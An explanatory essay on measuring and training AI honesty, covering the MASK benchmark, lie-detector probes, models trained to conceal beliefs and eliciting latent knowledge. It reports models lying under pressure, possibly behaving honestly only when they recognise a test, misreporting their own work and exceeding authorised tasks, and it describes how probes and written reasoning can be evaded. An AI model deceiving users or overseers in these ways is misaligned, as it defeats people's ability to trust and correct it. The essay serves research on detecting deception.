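| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
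|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest at least as often as any other model tested. But when the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once on 42% of the examples.

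Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model didn't lie, so small models score higher when they have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the ten-run version it disappeared. These results are good evidence that making models larger had not made them more honest, but only weak evidence that it had made them less honest.

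Some later models do much better. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying on 95% of examples when it reasoned before answering. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, against about 45% for Code World Model. The report describes this score as the proportion of honest responses. If it does not count evasions as honest, 88.3% is more impressive than the same score would be on Ren and colleagues' measure.

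Differences in honesty between models probably come mainly from how developers train them, as Ren and colleagues suggest. This explanation fits a finding in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) that models of similar size and accuracy can differ widely in honesty.

### Is the neutral answer what the model believes?

MASK depends on the neutral answers being honest. Ren and colleagues checked this indirectly. After GPT-4o had replied to a pressure prompt, they asked it whether its reply had been truthful, wording the question to take the model out of its role. Its answers agreed with MASK's label in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies.

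If GPT-4o had confessed every time, as a model trained to apologise might, it would have agreed with MASK on only about 67% of its clear replies, the share that were lies. The check is therefore evidence for the method, although both measures still rely on what the model says. Petruzella describes a similar difficulty with models' reports about their inner states, which he calls the "credibility trap". If a developer trains a model to say something about itself, the model may be saying it because of that training.

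A model that always lies about something would pass MASK. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to follow a secret rule and deny doing so. If such a model denies the rule in every neutral conversation, MASK will record the denial as its belief and score it as honest when it repeats the denial under pressure. Because MASK detects lies that depend on pressure, researchers need another way to find out what a model believes if its lie never varies, perhaps by examining the model's internals.

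A pressure prompt can also change what a model believes. If the prompt claims that new evidence puts the poverty rate at 4%, a model that repeats the figure may have been persuaded. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded such prompts and, where possible, asked about years covered by the model's training data.

The automatic judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples, so small differences between models may not mean much.

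### Is a model lying when it plays a part?

The imagined press officer is following instructions, so one could say that the model asserts nothing, like an actor or like Robin reading from her worksheet. Ren and colleagues answer that their prompts describe realistic situations, in which someone could use the output to deceive a real audience. They left out obvious fiction, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and prompts that openly told the model to lie. But the traditional definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend the audience to believe the statement, and MASK assumes this intention from the scenario without testing for it.

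The audience also matters. A ghostwriter who drafts a false press release helps to deceive the public, but he doesn't deceive the politician who ordered it. Some of MASK's scenarios test whether the model lies to its user, while others test whether it produces falsehoods for somebody else to use. A driver who wants to know about his brakes should care mostly about whether the model lies to its user. The model's honesty with him could be much better or much worse than its overall score. Averaged over all the models, though, no type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so ghostwriting alone doesn't explain them.

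A model's measured honesty depends partly on whether the judge thinks that continuing a user's false claim amounts to asserting it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests an automatic lie detector called Jev on examples in which the user supplies a draft containing a falsehood and asks the model to continue it. One draft said that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that adds a paragraph to this draft has claimed that the statement is true. One of Jev's scoring methods raised 13 false alarms, and in 11 of them the model had extended the user's false claim. Jev treated this as asserting the claim, whereas the reference judge had recorded no commitment to it.

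### Scoring evasions and inconsistent answers

Llama 3.2 1B had the best official honesty score of any model tested because it lied on only 13.1% of examples. But it was openly honest on only 13.9%, and on the remaining 73% it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. If we count only the examples on which a model was clearly honest or clearly lied, Llama 3.2 1B was honest on 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 64%, so their ranking reverses.

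*Smarter Models Lie Less* objects that a model can improve its official score by becoming more evasive or inconsistent, and asks why the public ranking doesn't use the share of honest answers. In a discussion under the forum post *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the test's creators defends keeping evasions in the total, arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies of commission. The creator considers it equally valid to leave out only the examples on which a model has no belief.

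Whether an evasion should count in a model's favour depends on the purpose of the score. A regulator worried about AI-written propaganda may be satisfied with a model that avoids taking a position. A driver who asks about his brakes and is told that opinions differ hasn't been lied to, but he still doesn't know whether to drive home.

### Hallucination and flattery

A *hallucination*, a false statement that a model produces without contradicting any belief, can also look like dishonesty. Suppose a driver asks for the minimum safe thickness of his brake pads, and the model gives a wrong figure. If it gives the same figure every time, it is like the honest but mistaken mechanic. If it gives a different figure each time, it has no belief on the matter, so the answer is worthless as evidence, but MASK doesn't count it as a lie. On Shiffrin's stricter definition, an agnostic speaker can lie, so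 a model that confidently invents a figure might be lying.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, is dishonest only when the model says something it doesn't believe. Suppose the model's neutral answer is that a grinding noise usually means worn brake pads, but the driver says he is sure it's only dust, and the model agrees. If it still treats the pads as worn when it answers related questions, such as whether he should drive over the Alps, it has told him something it doesn't believe. If its other answers change too, his opinion has changed its belief, at least for that conversation, and the model has been honest but too easily persuaded. A test that records only whether the model changed its answer can't distinguish dishonesty from being too easily persuaded.

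The distinction affects what a developer should do next, because more knowledge might correct a consistent error about brake pads but won't help when a model already has the right answer and says something else.

### When a model recognises the test

Nina noticed the chalk mark on the wheel nut and told the truth only where the driver could check. *Smarter Models Lie Less* warns that a sufficiently capable model could similarly distinguish invented scenarios from real ones and pretend to be honest in the tests.

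Suppose a model lies in 40% of the pressured situations it takes to be real, and in 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test prompts as tests, researchers will measure a lying rate of 12%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its lying rate in use will be about 38%. More test prompts of the same kind would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

Recognising a test could also make a model look less honest than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a game may say something false because it expects nobody to be deceived. This was one reason Ren and colleagues had people write the pressure prompts and avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which can reveal that a prompt is a test. Newer models may still recognise some prompts from their training data, because a thousand of the examples are public. Scale Labs uses the other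 500, which are private, for its ranking.

A developer could instead pick real conversations at random after they have ended, as the driver did with Nina's answers, and ask the model neutral questions about the same facts. This would measure honesty in ordinary use, though it could miss rare situations in which the model has a strong reason to lie.

Even a genuine MASK score may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game that requires players to deceive each other. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but were about average as impostors. With only 12 models, no relationship was statistically clear. A good impostor also isn't necessarily dishonest, since the other players know that somebody is bluffing.

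### Deception about the model's own work

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model described its own actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the company's bar for staying within its authorisation or for telling users about its work.

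Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it was hard to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause and then use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

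None of these accounts includes how often the model misreported its work or how OpenAI tested it, so we can't tell from them how serious the problem was. Jain's statement goes against OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing the model, which is a reason to believe the company found something wrong, although OpenAI also benefits from a reputation for caution.

Questions about a model's own work are more like the driver's question about the chalk mark than MASK's question about poverty. If a model says that it ran tests on some software, the developer can check this against a log of its actions. The model should also know the answer, so a false report looks like dishonesty. That inference is weaker after a long task, because the model may have lost track of what it did earlier and made an honest mistake. To find out, the developer could ask the model neutrally, from the same point in the task,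 to list every command it ran. If the list is correct and leaves out the tests, the model had the information it needed to report truthfully.

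## Can an AI's beliefs be checked without taking its word for them?

A developer who asks a model to list its commands is still relying on what the model says. So is anyone who uses MASK, which takes the model's neutral answers as its beliefs and can't detect a lie that never varies. If the developer could read a belief inside the model, he wouldn't need to assume that the model was honest. Suppose a mechanic's beliefs about brakes are right 90% of the time, but she lies half the time. Her answers are worthless as evidence, but if the driver could read her beliefs, they would have a likelihood ratio of 9. (Moran would object that this is no substitute for her word, because she hasn't taken responsibility for anything. A driver worried about his brakes could probably live with that.)

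The usual ways of getting honest answers out of people work badly on models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the payments that a proper scoring rule offers, and might not care about money even if it could. But researchers can see every number a model computes, change any of them, and start each conversation from the same state, and they can't do any of this with a person.

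### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every word into a new list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that tries to work out from the activations what the model believes. The same two philosophers had tested probes a year earlier. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the procedure:

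1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, and label them.
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations for its last word at one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the last word is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole statement.
3. They adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
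4. They apply the probe to new statements. It receives only the activations, never the words.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the output is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

We can picture a statement's activations as a point in space and the probe's weights as a direction. The further the point lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

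In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, to see whether what the probes had learned applied to a new subject. Their probes were small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than linear probes can. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly.

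### Truth, or something that goes with it?

They then tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Next, they trained new probes on all the original statements, including the science ones, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes got only 53% to 60% of the negated science statements right. A model that believes the earth orbits the sun should reject the negation, so the probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself. Similarly, an image classifier trained on pictures where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand may call a cow on a beach a camel.

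*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and suggests that success with negations depends more on the model than on the probe. It tests this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But it counts a probe as successful if it does better than chance, which is a low standard for anyone who wants to rely on its answers.

Adding more negations to the training statements would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a deeper problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and these are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online. One of the science statements, that humans have five senses, is widely believed but not clearly true. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed, instead of whether it is true, would do very well on such statements but fail where common belief is wrong. A developer who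 didn't know the answer would have no way to notice the failure. Philosophers have long discussed a more general version of this problem, which Williams and colleagues illustrate by asking what makes an internal pattern represent cats and not cat-shaped things.

An earlier method tried to do without labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues gave a model pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for the two are *p*₊ and *p*₋, training minimises:

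(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite statements should. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported that the probe's accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could internally represent a statement as true and still label it false. But accuracy was 62% on the only model they tested with the design that today's chatbots use.

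When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, whether or not they were true. The two outputs add up to about 1 and neither is near 0.5, so the probe met both requirements just by detecting the word "not". Other properties also meet them. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to 1.

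Even a probe that always got the facts right might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are always correct and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle believes his own predictions and buys shares based on them.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal pattern should meet before we treat it as a belief:

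- **Accuracy:** where the model ought to know the answer, the beliefs we read from the pattern should mostly be true. Otherwise they couldn't help explain why the model performs so well.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs should fit together. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the pattern should work across subjects. Without this, we couldn't trust it on a subject where we don't already know the answers.
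- **Use:** the model should rely on the pattern when it decides what to write.

The uncle's case fails the last condition. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and watching the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. This would be evidence that the pattern works like a belief. The test is harder to interpret if we don't know the model's goals, because a deceptive model also does better with true beliefs.

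A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. There is some evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no pattern that meets all four conditions, in which case they think it would not be very helpful to say that models have beliefs.

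### Catching models that were told to lie

Often a questioner only wants to know whether a model is lying now. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect this, using activations from pairs of prompts that led a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. This lowers the likelihood ratio of an alarm from about 96 to about 73, which is still far better than people achieve by watching each other.

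The institute's researchers then compared four lie detectors on a wider range of lies. They gave 31 models trivia questions, together with instructions that led them to answer honestly or to lie. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors worked as follows:

- The Apollo probe reads the activations while the model writes its reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" A model may answer "no" and still have different activations from one that was honest.
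- A third method asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and examines how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each.
- A judge, the model GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its reply.

All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, since capable models are the ones developers most need to check. But the models in this test were following instructions to lie, and a model might instead learn to lie during training.

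### Models trained to lie

Testing a lie detector on a model trained to lie is hard because the model may not be lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe the claim, or it may repeat the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding.

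So the researchers trained 13 models of their own. Some secretly believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model used the feminine form *allée*, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, these models acted on the hidden belief 60% of the time in the older version and 78% in the newer one. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

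The translation task is a way to draw out knowledge that a model conceals. The questioner asks for something that depends on the model's belief, without asking about the belief. Similarly, someone could learn what a mechanic believes about brakes by finding out what she does about the brakes on her own car.

The table gives median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

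| Detector | Same models before this training, told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe still gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time. But its alarm threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies, was in the wrong place. A developer could correct it only if they already had some confirmed lies from that model.

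To find out whether training had caused the drop, the researchers also told ordinary models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for it to detect. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even on these models, so they seem to have had trouble with this kind of lie with or without the training.

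These models may not resemble one that accidentally learns to lie. The researchers made all 13 from two closely related models by having them imitate a model following secret instructions. Earlier results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and lying replies, were also discouraging, with accuracy near chance in many settings. But some of the collection's labels may be wrong for the reason that prompted the new experiment.

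### How do researchers know which replies are lies?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on one type of lie can recognise others. It counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The label therefore depends on the model's other answers, as in MASK. A questioner who uses a probe trained on such labels is still relying on the model's word, given at a time when he thought it had no reason to lie.

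Cooney and colleagues describe this as a kind of circularity. Researchers must establish what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies they could uncover in some other way. A lie that no current method could uncover would either be missing from the test or be labeled "honest".

They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector could be one useful tool among several in an investigation. The stronger is that it could support a claim such as "this model does not believe that it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. They consider the stronger hope well out of reach. On GLM 5.1, a large model they had only told to lie, their best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If it catches 91% of lies and correctly passes 91% of honest replies, and one reply in ten is a lie, then 53% of the replies it flags will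 be lies, compared with 12% for people judging strangers. This would help a developer decide which replies to investigate, but it would prove very little about any single reply.

### Ways past a probe

A model can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that detects statements the speaker believes are false should miss a misleading truth, such as the mechanic's remark that most cars with this mileage need new brakes.

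Training can also defeat a probe more directly, by changing the activations that the probe reads. Nina could only change her answers about the wheel when she noticed the chalk mark. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, along with a model that the researchers trained to evade it. They recommend combining the method with other checks.

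Some researchers have instead trained language models to explain another model's activations in words. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this, and a 2026 post titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use". Even if these explanations improve, each will still be a statement by a language model, so the developer will need some reason to think that model is honest and competent.

### Written reasoning is another report

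Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is also the model's testimony and may not show how it reached its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Race or gender could influence its recommendations even if the reasons it gives mention neither. They cite Zhou and Joachims, who showed in 2023 that it is very easy to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't match how the model works.

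The judge that read written reasoning did best on the 13 models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But to verify the hidden beliefs, the researchers had discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them, which favoured this judge. The models had also learned to imitate both the reasoning and the replies, so the reasoning might not have produced the replies. The French translation is better evidence of the belief, because the feminine ending is part of the work the user asked for.

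Nobody had told the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that reading models' reasoning may become less useful as models get better at controlling what they write in it.

This matters most when the reasoning looks innocent. Suppose that 60% of a model's lies and 1% of its honest answers come with reasoning that looks incriminating. Such reasoning is then 60 times as likely to accompany a lie as an honest answer, while innocent-looking reasoning is only about 2.5 times as likely to accompany an honest answer as a lie. If the model learns to hide its lies better, so that only 6% come with incriminating reasoning, that 2.5 falls to 1.05, and innocent-looking reasoning becomes almost worthless as evidence of honesty. The developer would see fewer warning signs and might wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

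### What models say about themselves

A developer could also ask a model about its inner states. Anthropic has committed to interviewing each model it retires about its development and preferences. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating such answers as evidence of what they describe. The *reference condition* is that "I" must refer to the system that produces the words. The *causation condition* is that the state must help cause the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition, because today's weather did not help cause it.

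Šekrst tested two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions saved at different stages of training. The study gave these versions forty test items and collected about 90,000 continuations. One Pythia model, trained only to predict text, described itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and all 62 were accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, it tended to write the reply of an imagined person, such as an interviewee. Its "I" did not refer to the model, so its answers failed the reference condition.

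An OLMo model trained as an assistant usually did describe itself as an AI when asked about consciousness, but its answer depended on the wording:

| Request | Said it was conscious | Denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 9 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

When asked for a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with activities such as jogging through a park. The share of continuations in which it referred to itself as an AI also fell from 34% to 5% when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn.

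The training text shows that the denials came from the example conversations used to turn OLMo into an assistant. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, in those conversations. It occurs 0.28 times per billion in a close match for OLMo's first training text, which is much larger, and never in the 383 billion tokens that Pythia learned from. Whoever chose the conversations could not check whether the denials were true of the model.

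A phrase learned from other people can still be informative as a report. Humans learn to talk about pain this way, and we have independent evidence that their reports vary with the pain, for example with the strength of its cause. Šekrst found no such evidence for these models and concludes that they have not met the causation condition, but does not conclude that they couldn't. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the far larger models that companies now sell.

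The argument counts equally against a model's claim to be conscious and its claim not to be, as in Petruzella's credibility trap. But some self-reports are easier to check. For example, researchers can compare a model's stated uncertainty about its answers with how often those answers are right.

To show that a report depends on an inner state, researchers need to change the state while keeping the question the same. In a 2025 experiment by Berg and colleagues, suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play made models claim to have experiences almost every time. The researchers took this as a hint that models' usual denials of experience are an act. Šekrst thinks the models may be drawing on human self-descriptions in their training text, without representing this as a performance. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers changed features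 linked to deception, not the experience the models claimed to have.

Another 2025 experiment, by Jack Lindsey, comes closer. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Anthropic's Opus models did so about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate was 1%, a report of an inserted concept is 20 times as likely when there is one as when there isn't, while the absence of a report is only about 1.2 times as likely when there isn't one. Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable and dependent on context. Even a model that noticed every inserted concept would have shown only that it can report on its own activations accurately, and it could still lie about them if it had a reason to.

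## Can an AI be trained to say what it believes?

A model that can report accurately on its own activations could still lie about them, so a developer needs some way to make it honest. A scoring rule has to reward each honest answer when it is given. Training could do more, because it changes how the model answers everyone afterwards. But trainers can reward only the answers they can judge, and they most need honest answers about things they can't observe.

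### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem, often called ELK. *Latent knowledge* is what an AI system has worked out about facts that its questioners cannot observe.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond.

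To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera was no longer showing the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter* that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stayed honest in harder cases.

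Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

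When the diamond is gone but the video looks fine, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Extra cameras might catch the theft. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a good enough planner might fool every camera. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

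### Two code reviewers with the same score

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more everyday example. A company trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict the engineer's label. They call a model that predicts the label an *evaluation simulator*, because it gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct.

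Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of training code without a single mistake. The company then uses the model on 1,000 new pieces, of which 100 have faults too subtle for him to see. If the model can detect every fault, the results are:

| | Right about the training code | Right about the new code | Engineer's score for the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
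| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

The training scores can't distinguish the two reviewers, and the engineer's scores on the new code favour the wrong one.

The evaluation simulator may have found all 100 faults, but it has learned to give whatever answer the engineer would give. It needs no plan to deceive anyone to do this. For the company, the result is much the same as with Nina, the mechanic who told the truth only where the driver could check.

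### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Trainers can't directly reward a model for saying what it believes, because they can't see its beliefs. Where they know the truth, they can reward true answers instead. Friedl and colleagues work out when this is equivalent to rewarding the model for saying what it believes.

A *causal influence diagram* can describe the world as a graph whose arrows show which facts affect which others, what the AI system observes and what earns it a reward. A second diagram represents the system's beliefs about the world. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed.

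They illustrate the difference with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly call a player offside and he repeats the call, he is honest but not truthful, and nobody with his information could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he is not truthful because he misjudged his linesmen.

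Honesty and truthfulness coincide if we rule out both kinds of failure. The argument has three steps:

1. A system that does almost as well as possible, however its environment changes, must have an almost accurate picture of how that environment works. Friedl and colleagues take this from an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt.
2. If the system's observations leave only one possible answer, a perfectly accurate picture would give that answer a probability of 1.
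3. A system whose probabilities are off by at most 0.3 would still give it at least 0.7. The true answer is then the system's best guess, so it is honest exactly when it is truthful.

Even a less well-informed system has a reason to be honest if its reward depends on the truth. A code reviewer that puts the chance of a fault at 70% will earn the reward 70% of the time by reporting one and 30% by passing the code. But this works only if whoever gives the reward knows the truth.

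### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain memory fault 80% of the time, and the training code contains some examples. A model that detects one will earn the reward 20% of the time by reporting it and 80% of the time by approving the code. If he overlooked the fault only 30% of the time, reporting it would earn the reward 70% of the time, so occasional slips do little harm. Mistakes are harmful when the model can learn to expect them, because its best guess about the engineer's label then differs from its best guess about the code.

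Friedl and colleagues prove that if training contains such learnable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward in every training situation is an evaluation simulator. They call such systems "robustly capable". An honest reviewer loses points on the memory faults, so it doesn't count as robustly capable, however good it is at finding faults. The theorem establishes which behaviour earns the most reward, but real training may stop before a model reaches that maximum, and so might still produce an honest one.

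### Why correct feedback is not enough

If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. They differ only on code he would misjudge. Friedl and colleagues prove that if any such code exists, a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator. Adding correct labels won't remove the risk, because the engineer can't correctly label the code he would misjudge.

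Despite the paper's title, this result shows only that training may fail, not that it will. It would hold whether one training run in a million produced an evaluation simulator or all of them did. Most pupils learn addition, even though a similar proof would show that no exercise book can guarantee they will, since infinitely many other rules give the same answers to every sum in the book.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

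- **Feedback on behaviour only.** The reward depends on the model's answers and on facts the trainers can observe. Nothing inside the model affects it.
- **Indifference.** If two systems earn equally high rewards, the training method might produce either.
- **Shared concepts.** Trainers and model divide the world into the same facts, and every question refers clearly to one of them.

Trainers might avoid the result by using feedback from inside the model, or by finding a method that favours honest systems. Their task is harder if the model's concepts differ from human ones. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a crucial part of the problem, because a predictor might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", and it would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer about the diamond.

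### Might learning favour honesty?

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce a direct translator, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Similarly, a code reviewer that has learned to find faults would also have to learn the engineer's blind spots to become an evaluation simulator.

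Some evidence supports this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from a weaker one. The strong models corrected some of the weak model's mistakes, although the training never gave them the right answers, but they copied others. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to survive, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can earn a lot of reward.

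An evaluation simulator can also be simpler than an honest reporter. Guessing what a person would conclude from a video may take much less computation than translating everything a complicated predictor has worked out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to counter this by rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could still score very well by using that internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit what a person can see, then describing the one it chose.

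If training tends to produce evaluation simulators, trainers could try to change which evaluator the model simulates. Harris and colleagues include a description of the evaluator in every training prompt. When they use the trained model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts.

Researchers tested this on one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. A label in the prompt showed how easily the evaluator awarding the points could be swayed. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen.

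The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The first figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed. The trainers could easily have checked these sums, and honesty already earned more reward whenever agreement earned less than 1 point. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about code that no available evaluator understands. A model might have no accurate idea of what a perfect evaluator would say about such code.

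### Using the model's internals, or removing its goals

Trainers could also reward a model for satisfying a lie detector that reads its activations. The impossibility result wouldn't apply, since it assumes feedback on behaviour only. But the model might learn to evade the detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that such training reduces deception, provided that the detector catches a large share of lies, the model learns from answers it didn't just generate, and a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

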